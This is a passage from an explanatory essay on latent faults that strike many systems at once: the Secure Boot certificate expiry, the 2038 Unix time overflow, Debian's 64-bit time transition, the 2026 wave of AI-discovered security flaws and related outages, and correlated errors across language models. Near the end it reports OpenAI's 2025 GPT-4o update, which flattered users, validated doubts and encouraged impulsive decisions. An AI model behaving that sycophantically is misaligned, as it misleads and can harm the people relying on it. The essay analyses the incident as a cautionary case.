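Microsoft rolled out the certificates in stages. Its monthly updates began to include lists of "high confidence" devices in January 2026 and added more devices in February (Microsoft, 2026). By June most supported PCs were in this group, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026). Microsoft told the site that devices received the certificates only after "sufficient successful update signals", which probably means the update had already worked on similar machines. Because Windows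 PCs can report their results to Microsoft automatically, most owners do not have to question suppliers one by one, as British hospitals did before 2000.

A task on each PC runs every 12 hours and makes the changes in order. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*, it first adds the new Windows certificate to the trusted list. The order matters because the firmware would reject a start-up program signed with a certificate it did not yet trust.

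Even so, the repair caused failures. HP released firmware to prepare its PCs, but some of the PCs got stuck at the screen for BitLocker, Windows' disk-encryption feature. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reports that the certificates could then fail to install. In July, after two of the old certificates had expired, Microsoft was still withholding the update from models with known problems while manufacturers worked on their firmware. This was sensible, because an owner is worse off with a PC that cannot start than with one that loses some protection by missing the update.

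Neither Microsoft nor the PC makers appear to have published a count of unprepared machines. Windows Latest's *Microsoft: Don't panic if you missed the Windows 11 Secure Boot update* (2026) says only that "a meaningful number" still showed a warning at the June deadline, and that Microsoft would keep installing certificates for months. If 1% of a billion PCs were unprepared, that would be ten million. Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) notes that older devices may be unable to install the certificate if their manufacturer no longer updates them. PCs running Windows versions that no longer get updates won't receive it either, unless their owners have joined Microsoft's extended support programme.

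Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, says most companies cannot tell which of their PCs still hold the old certificates, because ordinary security tools do not read that part of the firmware. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this claim, but its explanation is plausible. It also describes a latent fault that the certificate update can create. If an updated PC loses its firmware settings, as can happen when a technician replaces the main circuit board, it may go back to trusting only the 2011 certificates. It will then refuse to run the newer start-up program. Microsoft supplies a recovery tool, but the owner has to know about it.

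Microsoft has already published the next deadlines. Certificates used by Windows Update expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). These deadlines matter more than the 2026 one because an unprepared PC could stop getting security fixes, although owners who are late can still recover.

### How a 32-bit clock runs out

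The 2038 fault comes from Unix time, the count of seconds since the start of 1970. Many programs store it as a signed 32-bit number, which uses one binary digit for the sign and 31 for the size. The largest value it can hold is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647

The count reaches this value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, it carries over into the sign bit and becomes negative.

| True time (UTC) | Stored digits | Value | Date the program reads |
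|---|---|---|---|
| 03:14:07 | 0111…1111 | 2,147,483,647 | 19 January 2038, 03:14:07 |
| 03:14:08 | 1000…0000 | −2,147,483,648 | 13 December 1901, 20:45:52 |

The overflow comes at the same instant everywhere, so no time zone will be able to warn another.

Unix, as described in its first manual in 1971, counted time in sixtieths of a second, which would fill 32 bits in a little over two years. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) recounts how the designers switched to counting whole seconds from 1970, so they knew about the limit and chose a new one that seemed far enough away.

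### Failures before 2038

A program that calculates future dates fails early, as the Racal card terminals did in 1999. AOLserver, a web server program, allowed some database requests one billion seconds so that they would in effect never time out. The latest start time for which this worked was

2,147,483,647 − 1,000,000,000 = 1,147,483,647

which fell on 13 May 2006. After that the deadline overflowed into the past and the software crashed. In the same way, a program that handles 30-year loans has had to deal with dates beyond the limit since January 2008, and one that issues ten-year certificates will meet them in January 2028. These early failures give other programmers time to look for the same mistake, but a device that reads only the current date will give no such warning.

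A wrong clock can also trigger the fault at any time. Computers often set their clocks from internet time servers or GPS, and attackers can fake both. Umbelino, who works at the security company Bitsight, says its laboratory has crashed systems and corrupted their logs this way. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that the fuel-tank gauge maker Dover has issued updates for a flaw that let attackers disable a gauge by changing its clock. The fault could also be triggered by accident. Telstra's faulty card set its network's clocks back to 2006, and a card that jumped ahead to 2038 would cause the overflow in any equipment that used its time.

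Umbelino argues that people should therefore call the fault a vulnerability. This is useful because security teams already have procedures for ranking vulnerabilities and pressing suppliers to fix them, whereas programmers can put off a bug due in 2038 for years.

### The Exchange failure of 1 January 2022

Microsoft's mail server software, Exchange, ran into the same limit without any clock overflowing. Its malware scanner used regularly updated signature files with version numbers built from their dates. The first number for 1 January 2022 was 2201010001, made up of the year 22, month 01, day 01 and a four-digit counter. The scanner tried to store this as a signed 32-bit number, but as the software company PDQ points out, it is above the limit of 2,147,483,647. Numbers from 31 December 2021 began with 211231, so they still fitted.

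The scanner crashed and messages piled up in queues. Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* attributes the failure to "a latent date issue" and tells customers they must apply the fix themselves.

A search for code that uses Unix time would have missed this fault. Setting a server's clock forward probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the number came from Microsoft's file. A thorough test needs realistic future data as well as a clock set forward.

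### Rebuilding Debian

Storing the time in 64 binary digits prevents the 2038 overflow and works for about 292 billion years. Most newer computers already do this. The Linux kernel has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit machines since version 5.6, released in 2020. But programs usually get the time through a shared collection of code called the C library. The main C library for Linux added 64-bit time for these machines in 2021, though each program has to opt in, according to the Linux news site LWN.

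Programs that exchange dates have to change together. Suppose a library gives other programs a record containing the time a file was last changed, followed by the file's size. A 32-bit time takes up four bytes, so the size starts at the fifth byte, but with a 64-bit time it starts at the ninth. An old program will still read the size from the fifth byte onward, where most machines now store the upper half of the time. Until 2106 that half is zero, so the program will treat the file as empty. It may keep running and could discard the user's data.

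Debian, a volunteer-run operating system based on Linux, had to deal with this across its whole collection of software. Developers' slides for a MiniDebConf, a small Debian conference, report that 6,429 of its 35,960 packages (18%) contained the usual name for a Unix time value. Many used the time only internally. To find the libraries that passed it to other programs, the developers had to compile each library's interface, and about 1,650 would not compile at first. The proposal discussed in Debian (2023) estimated that 4,900 to 6,200 packages would need rebuilding.

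The developers also renamed the affected libraries so that the installer would not combine an old program with a new library. Langasek (2024), a Debian and Ubuntu developer, put the number of renamed packages at more than 1,200. According to Phoronix's *Debian 64-bit time_t Transition Underway For Addressing Y2038 Problem On 32-bit Systems*, he called the transition the largest of its kind in Debian's history. The developers included libraries they only presumed would be affected, which was a reasonable precaution because a missed library could silently corrupt data.

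Debian 13 came out with the change in August 2025, 27 months after the proposal. According to release notes reproduced by Tokyo Debian (2025), owners of 32-bit ARM machines must rebuild any software from outside Debian and check it for silent data loss. The project did not apply the change to i386, its version for old 32-bit PCs, because people mainly use it to run old programs. Often nobody can rebuild these programs, and changing the libraries would break them now to prevent a failure in 2038.

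### Devices that nobody can easily update

Debian's developers had the source code for their packages and could rebuild them centrally. The owner of a router or security camera usually has neither the code nor any way to change it, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the product. Unless such a device can keep working with a wrong date, its owner has to replace it before 2038.

Umbelino has tried to count the exposed equipment by looking at devices that answer over the internet.

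| Equipment | Devices found | Estimate of those at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time servers that reveal their operating system | About 200,000 | Almost 60%, or nearly 120,000 |
| Apache web servers on Debian | About 900,000 | About 76,000 |
| Boa web servers | About 500,000 | Almost all |
| Fuel-tank gauges | 5,000 to 10,000 | Most |

Boa is a small web server built into cameras, printers and industrial equipment. Its official version has not been maintained since 2005. Its developers noted the 2038 limit in September 1999, on a page assuring users that Boa was ready for the year 2000.

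The rows add up to about 700,000 devices, perhaps with some overlap. This total excludes equipment that can't be reached from the internet, which is probably most of the vulnerable equipment. However, the table counts systems that probably store time in 32 bits, and many of those might only show a wrong date. Very few of the controllers that Kraft tested before 2000 had a fault that mattered. The share for time servers is also hard to generalise, because about 1.3 million others in the sample returned too little information to assess, and older software may be more likely to reveal such details.

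Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 fuel-tank gauges would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each, and take three to six years because of permits and a shortage of technicians. If it took six years, work would have to start by January 2032. Owners first need to know which gauges would stop working and which would only log the wrong date, since many gauges may need only an update or a manual procedure.

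### Easier and harder than in 1999

In autumn 2026 the overflow is as far away as the year 2000 was in autumn 1988. Only a few organisations had begun repairs by then, including the New York Stock Exchange, which according to Umbelino had spent more than $20 million by 1987. Linux and Debian already have their repairs, so programmers are well ahead of the earlier timetable. Much of the work is rebuilding programs with a longer time value, and suppliers can send the rebuilt programs to millions of machines over the internet, whereas in 1999 many owners had to install each correction by hand.

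Umbelino still thinks the task is far bigger than in 1999, partly because the number of connected devices has grown from about 50 million to more than 30 billion. That comparison exaggerates the difference. The first figure omits most of the payroll computers and factory controllers that people repaired before 2000, because they were not on the internet, and the second includes many devices that already use 64-bit time. Even a device with a 32-bit processor can keep 64-bit time with suitable software.

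His concern about embedded devices is better founded. SecurityWeek reports that he has confirmed the fault in cars, routers, alarms and smart televisions. Nobody has a list of all the affected models, and no single company controls the equipment that will overflow in 2038. By comparison, Microsoft had to replace only one supplier's certificates, on PCs that mostly accept automatic updates, and it still missed some of them.

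The incentives to make repairs are also weak. The Epochalypse Project, a volunteer effort that Umbelino founded with the security researcher Trey Darley, points out that whoever makes a repair pays for it, while the benefits spread worldwide. It also notes that much of the affected code is free software, for which nobody is clearly responsible. Auditors did much to force action before 2000, but if they wait until 2036 to ask about 2038, a replacement programme that takes six years will not finish in time.

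Buyers can act much sooner by refusing new equipment that has the fault. Umbelino says manufacturers are still making such equipment, and if a factory installs a controller with a 15-year life today, it will still be running in 2041.

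## The 2026 effort to repair software flaws found by AI

In 2026 organisations also had to repair a large number of security flaws, which, unlike the 2038 fault, had no set date. A security flaw is a latent fault that is triggered when an attacker finds and uses it. Many of these flaws had been in common software for years or even decades, and in April 2026 AI models began to find them far faster than people could.

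The first of these models was Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Commentators soon compared this with the Y2K repairs. Organisations everywhere again had to search old code for faults and update their systems at about the same time, and if they succeeded, the public would again notice very little.

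### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in early testing. Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and get owners to install it. The clearest example of finished repairs comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose engineers combined Anthropic's models with their existing test tools and fixed 271 bugs for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

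The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifying number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. This may understate Glasswing's results, because companies can publish flaws under their own names and often wait until they have a fix. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI searches account for most of the year's total, so other people using similar tools probably found most of the flaws.

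Some of the increase comes from record-keeping. VulnCheck and GitHub added old flaws to the list, and more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. But the list also grew much faster late in the year. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months, or about 240 a day, and reaching CVE.ICU's November total then required more than 500 a day. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), FIRST, an association of security response teams, gave a median forecast in February of about 59,000 for the whole year, though the forecast's range extended to nearly 118,000.

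Suppliers also fixed more flaws. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, against 309 a year earlier, and one update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, against 11. Business Standard gives Microsoft's July total as 642, while *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) gives 622 for the main monthly release. Either figure was a record at the time. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than a thousand in November, after an even busier October.

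This work takes a lot of people. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found, according to a CNBC report that Hendrix and Faler cite. Volunteer projects could not bring in contractors on that scale. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed his team.

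Experts disagree about whether AI-prompted repairs have peaked. In early November Linus Torvalds saw signs that they had, but within a week Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, reportedly warned that the main wave was still a few months away. Torvalds knows the Linux kernel best, and a peak there may not mean that repairs have peaked in software that fewer people have searched for flaws.

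### Dash's comparison with the year 2000

The technology writer Dash (2026) compared the situation to Y2K in *Y2K 2.0* on 10 April, soon after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. He argues that for two decades programmers have built their products from shared code, assuming that somebody else has checked it. The new models let attackers find flaws in that code cheaply, so every organisation has to update its systems at once. Dash also considers the problem worse than the year 2000 fault because nobody knows the deadline ("what date the new millennium starts") or which systems have the flaws.

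Dash believes the repairs before 2000 prevented serious harm, but he doubts this effort will go as well. He thinks the American agencies that might have led it have lost much of their expertise, and that millions of devices will never get an update.

Later disclosures support Dash's point about shared code. In October researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and in November another in Java, which about 90% of the largest American companies use. Thousands of organisations shared each faulty component, as with Borland's date routine in 1992, and had to install the same repair.

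Managers and auditors had a fixed deadline before 2000, but security flaws have none. The nearest equivalent is the day the supplier publishes a repair, because attackers can then compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what has changed. Google warned in November that attackers now use AI to do this without human involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026). A published repair therefore protects the owners who install it but increases the danger to those who have not. Countries that started their Y2K repairs late benefited from the work others had already done, whereas late starters now face attackers who have learned from the published repairs.

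It is hard to say how long owners have to repair a flaw before it is attacked. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Another security company, Recorded Future, says the average time attackers needed fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies cannot be measuring the same thing, but both report a decline. Clubic describes an extreme case, in which the first attempted attack on a supermarket refrigeration controller came 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in a public database.

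The flaws vary, so they take longer to repair than two-digit years did. A team in 1998 could look for date fields and apply the same windowing fix to most of them, but a programmer today has to understand each security flaw separately. The variety also makes a general failure less likely, because no single event can trigger 100,000 different flaws. An attacker could still strike every copy of one popular program on the same day.

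Quiggin's objection to the year 2000 spending also applies here. Attackers use only about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, so an owner who repairs everything makes about 70 repairs for each flaw that attackers use (1 ÷ 0.014). The objection is weaker than it was for date faults, because attackers would turn to other flaws if owners left them open, whereas a harmless date fault stayed harmless even if nobody repaired it. In June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, took a middle course by dropping its fixed deadlines and telling organisations to start with the flaws already under attack and the machines that outsiders can reach over the internet.

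By July CISA's list of exploited flaws had grown no faster than before, and sceptics took this as a sign of excessive alarm. The list grew faster later in the year. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by the small firm KBY Technologies, found 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. This 45% rise is serious, but much smaller than the rise in disclosed flaws.

Hendrix and Faler found at least 25 names for the flood of software flaws, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then worked on such flaws at CISA, objected that names like these make the problem sound unsolvable. Dash's comparison to Y2K is better in that respect, because people largely repaired the year 2000 fault.

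### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, several large American organisations had computer failures, and many people blamed the rush to install repairs. The table lists what each organisation confirmed and, separately, what is known about any link to security repairs. It draws mainly on KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (an Associated Press report) and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026).

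| Organisation | Date | Confirmed cause | Link to a security repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | Latent defect in a network fix from July | Unknown, because Microsoft has not said what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Bad router installation during a line upgrade | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware | None shown |
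| United Airlines | 16 November | System outage, with no detailed cause | None shown |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | Unknown, because Apple has not described the update |
| Marriott | 17 November | "Technical issue" | None shown |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Degradation during routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed repairs for PHP |
| National Weather Service | 17 November | Routine network maintenance | None shown |

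Microsoft has published the most detail. In July it sent a fix to the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email and office services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. Its load tests had used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines.

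On 12 November two ordinary events exposed it. An automatic backup measure moved traffic from Teams, the company's meeting software, onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service for another reason. The remaining servers had to carry about 16% more than usual (100 ÷ 86) as well as the Teams traffic. When some of them stopped responding, the system passed their work to the others, and the failure cascaded. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and a separate fault let the failure spread worldwide.

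Recovery took almost 24 hours. Each server that came back met a backlog of traffic and stopped again, and Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and return it to the group, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and said AI tools had played no part.

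The FAA's failure began when a technician from its contractor L3Harris was replacing equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, because the old copper telephone line there was due to close. He did not know that the new fibre line had a fault. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA made a preliminary finding on 1 December that he had forced the installation through, flooding the network with messages. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both explanations could be right, since a network should be able to survive one bad installation.

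The flood disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 that evening. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, though some would have been cancelled anyway. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that on 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris and his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company. Nobody involved has connected the work with a security flaw.

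The NSA's outage has the best evidence of a link to the repairs. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after the PHP repairs some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. He oversees the agency and had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. But this was one remark in a television interview, and the agency has not published an account to support it.

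The wider claim linking the outages to the rush to repair software rests on inference. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was putting organisations under pressure to install many repairs at once. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, said of the outages, "I suspect that is what occurred here", according to a Financial Times report cited in Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or AI dependency.

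Coincidence is more likely than Marlin suggests. Suppose that an outage at any of 100 organisations would make national news, and that each has one such outage a year, at a random time. Six or more would then happen in the same week about once every 72 weeks. With 200 organisations, it would happen about one week in five. The real numbers are unknown. Journalists also look harder for outages once a pattern seems to have begun, so people heard about an hour-long outage at a weather website that few would have heard about in a quieter week.

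No one has shown a shared cause for these outages, and the causes known so far differ. Pressure to repair flaws quickly could still have contributed to several of them. Organisations that make twice as many changes can expect about twice as many failures. That would produce more outages over a year, but it would not explain why these happened in the same week.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

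Two years earlier, a protective update had caused many computers to fail at once. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a small file of new detection rules. One rule required Falcon to check a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because Falcon loaded the same file.

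CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Technicians had to start many of them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. About ten days later, CrowdStrike said roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

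The damage depended on who happened to use the product, according to *CrowdStrike outage disrupts travel and business worldwide after faulty update* (Duncan, Gilbert and colleagues, 2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston called off all non-urgent operations and appointments, according to WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages*. New York's fire department kept working by radio, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Global chaos* (2024) describes as part of its backup procedures. Apple and Linux computers did not crash, so organisations with a mixture of systems kept some of them running.

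CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of Falcon, but not its rule files. The company has since released those files in stages, starting with its own machines, and let customers choose when to receive them.

Cloudflare also released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to its data centres in hundreds of cities at once. On 5 December 2025 it made such a change while trying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind its network failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) commits the company to controlled rollouts for configuration changes as well. At both companies, a measure meant to prevent harm caused the failure, as with the patch that disabled the American satellite ground station in 2000.

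### Repairing quickly or in stages

If a supplier sends a repair to all machines at once, attackers have less time to use the flaw, but a bad repair can disable every machine. A staggered rollout should limit the damage to the first group, but it leaves the other machines open to attack for longer.

A simple comparison shows when staging is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the repair disables the machines that install it, and c the cost of one disabled machine. Let d be the number of days that staging delays the repair, h the chance per day that attackers break into an unrepaired machine, and b the cost of one break-in. For a machine outside the first group, staging is better if

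q × c > d × h × b

Suppose that one repair in 1,000 is bad, that staging takes two days, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as a crash. Staging is then better if h is below 0.00005, meaning that attackers break into fewer than one unrepaired machine in 20,000 each day. Most flaws fall well below that rate because attackers never use them. A flaw already under attack on a public web server could be far above it, which supports CISA's advice to repair such machines first.

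The comparison uses a fixed cost, c, for each crash. But when millions of machines crash at once, owners wait much longer for help, so c rises and staging becomes more valuable. Break-ins can also happen at the same time once attackers have automated them.

Larger updates are more likely to include a bad fix. If each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, an update with 622 fixes has about a 6% chance of containing at least one bad one, and an update with 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance. Owners often cannot install the fixes separately, so they have to accept the risk from all of them to get the one they urgently need.

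Staged rollout did not catch the defect in Microsoft's July fix, just as it had missed SoftBank's expired certificate. Longer stages might not have exposed either fault, and they would have given attackers more time. Limiting how far a failure can spread is more useful for faults like these. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller zones.

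CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost immediately. If the company had first sent it to 1% of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay adds little risk even when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, so suppliers rarely have a good reason to skip staged releases. They can use stages of an hour or two for the most dangerous flaws and several days for the rest.

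Owners can also reduce the danger while they wait by taking a machine off the public internet. Dash expects more of them to ask whether a device needs to be online. The manufacturer of the supermarket refrigeration controllers stopped issuing repairs in March, so the only other remedy is to replace them.

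## What could make many AI systems fail at once

The flaws that AI models found in 2026 were in ordinary software, but AI systems can also contain latent faults. Many of them could fail together, as the smelter controllers did, if they shared both a fault and a trigger. Researchers have measured shared faults in many experiments, but they have much less evidence about shared triggers. Some of the suggested triggers are still conjecture.

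### One model behind many products

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. Most firms that sell an AI product rent a model from one of these companies and add their own instructions, data and software. A law firm's research tool and a shop's chatbot can therefore run on the same model, much as several British phone brands depended on O2's network. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), lists dependence on a few model suppliers as one reason many customers could suffer losses at once.

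Copies of one model make largely the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures the correlation between the errors of pairs of agents, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. For agents using the same model, it averaged 0.68. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n systems into the number of independent systems that would provide as much information:

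n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten agents this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. When ten such agents traded in a prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

### Similar mistakes in different models

A company that rents models from several suppliers may still have this problem, because models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Pairs of accurate models were also more likely to do so, even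 when they came from different companies. This is a problem for customers, who usually want the most accurate models.

Studies from 2026 used newer models and different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents instead of students.

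| Study | Models and task | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, 14,042 questions with four options | Same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models, 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | Same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 pairs of sentences | All nine wrong on 51 pairs, against fewer than one if independent |
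| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models, 400 pairs of answers | Joint errors 7.7 times as common as if independent |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs, one million inputs | Two or more programs wrong on 429 inputs, against 115 if independent |

The nine models in Kohli's study had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

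The coding agents often made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in three programming languages and among several companies' agents.

Comparing shared errors with chance is a weak test for the two leaderboards, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by measuring how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, and most of the pairs they examined still shared more errors than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged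 0.09 for the fifth of pairs whose writing differed most in structure and 0.17 for the most similar fifth.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard for every model, so models fail on them together even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg was also an author of the 2025 study.

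Jo and colleagues also point out that this method treats a blind spot shared by all the models as a sign that the question is hard, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models.

Two other results suggest that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how weaker models performed. When they accounted for it, the correlation between leading models stayed almost the same on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

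The reason two models fail together makes little difference to someone who relies on a backup. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because adding another company's model won't help with questions that are hard for every model.

### From test questions to systems in use

These experiments are good evidence that different models share faults, but they do not show how often AI products will fail at the same time. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong. Researchers also give every model the same question, whereas the law firm's tool and the shop's chatbot rarely receive the same request at the same time. Many products have tools, memory and other software around the model, which could correct a wrong answer or make its consequences worse. Tieman and Markou leave tests of such systems to future work.

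A simulation by Kim and colleagues is a little closer to real use. In it, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had ranked them at random. However, even 20 good recruiters working separately would reject many of the same unsuitable people, so the difference overstates the effect of shared errors.

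### A supplier's update

The best-documented shared trigger is an update from the company that runs a model. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

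By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

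OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model was already flattering users during this test, whereas the certificate fault in SoftBank's trial was not yet active. But people often enjoy agreement, so a test based on what they liked was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

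This was a common-cause failure, but milder than most date faults. Although the new version reached everyone within two days, people encountered the fault in separate conversations, and ChatGPT kept working. Recovery was also easier than after the CrowdStrike update, because OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers without anyone visiting users' computers.

### Retirements and outages

Businesses that rent a model can often stay on a particular dated version, which protects them from a bad update for a while. But when the supplier retires that version, they all have to move by the same deadline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this could change many businesses' risks at once. For example, instructions that a company wrote for the old model might produce different behaviour in the new one. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a retirement that caused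 widespread failures.

The announced retirement of an AI model resembles the year 2000 problem, because customers know the date and can test the replacement beforehand. They cannot do this if a supplier withdraws a model suddenly.

An outage is easier to notice than a change in behaviour, because the products that depend on the model stop working. The products' owners can switch to another supplier if they have prepared for it, but many will try at the same time. Suppose that three suppliers each handle a third of all requests and have 20% spare capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each will receive 50% more requests than usual. The outage could then become a cascade, as SoftBank's did on a smaller scale when its customers' phones congested the older 3G network.

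The insurance paper also notes that each supplier offers several families of models with different weaknesses. This variety should help with some faults, although Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 among three of Google's Gemini models. Variety would not help if the supplier's whole service went down.

### Events and texts that many systems read

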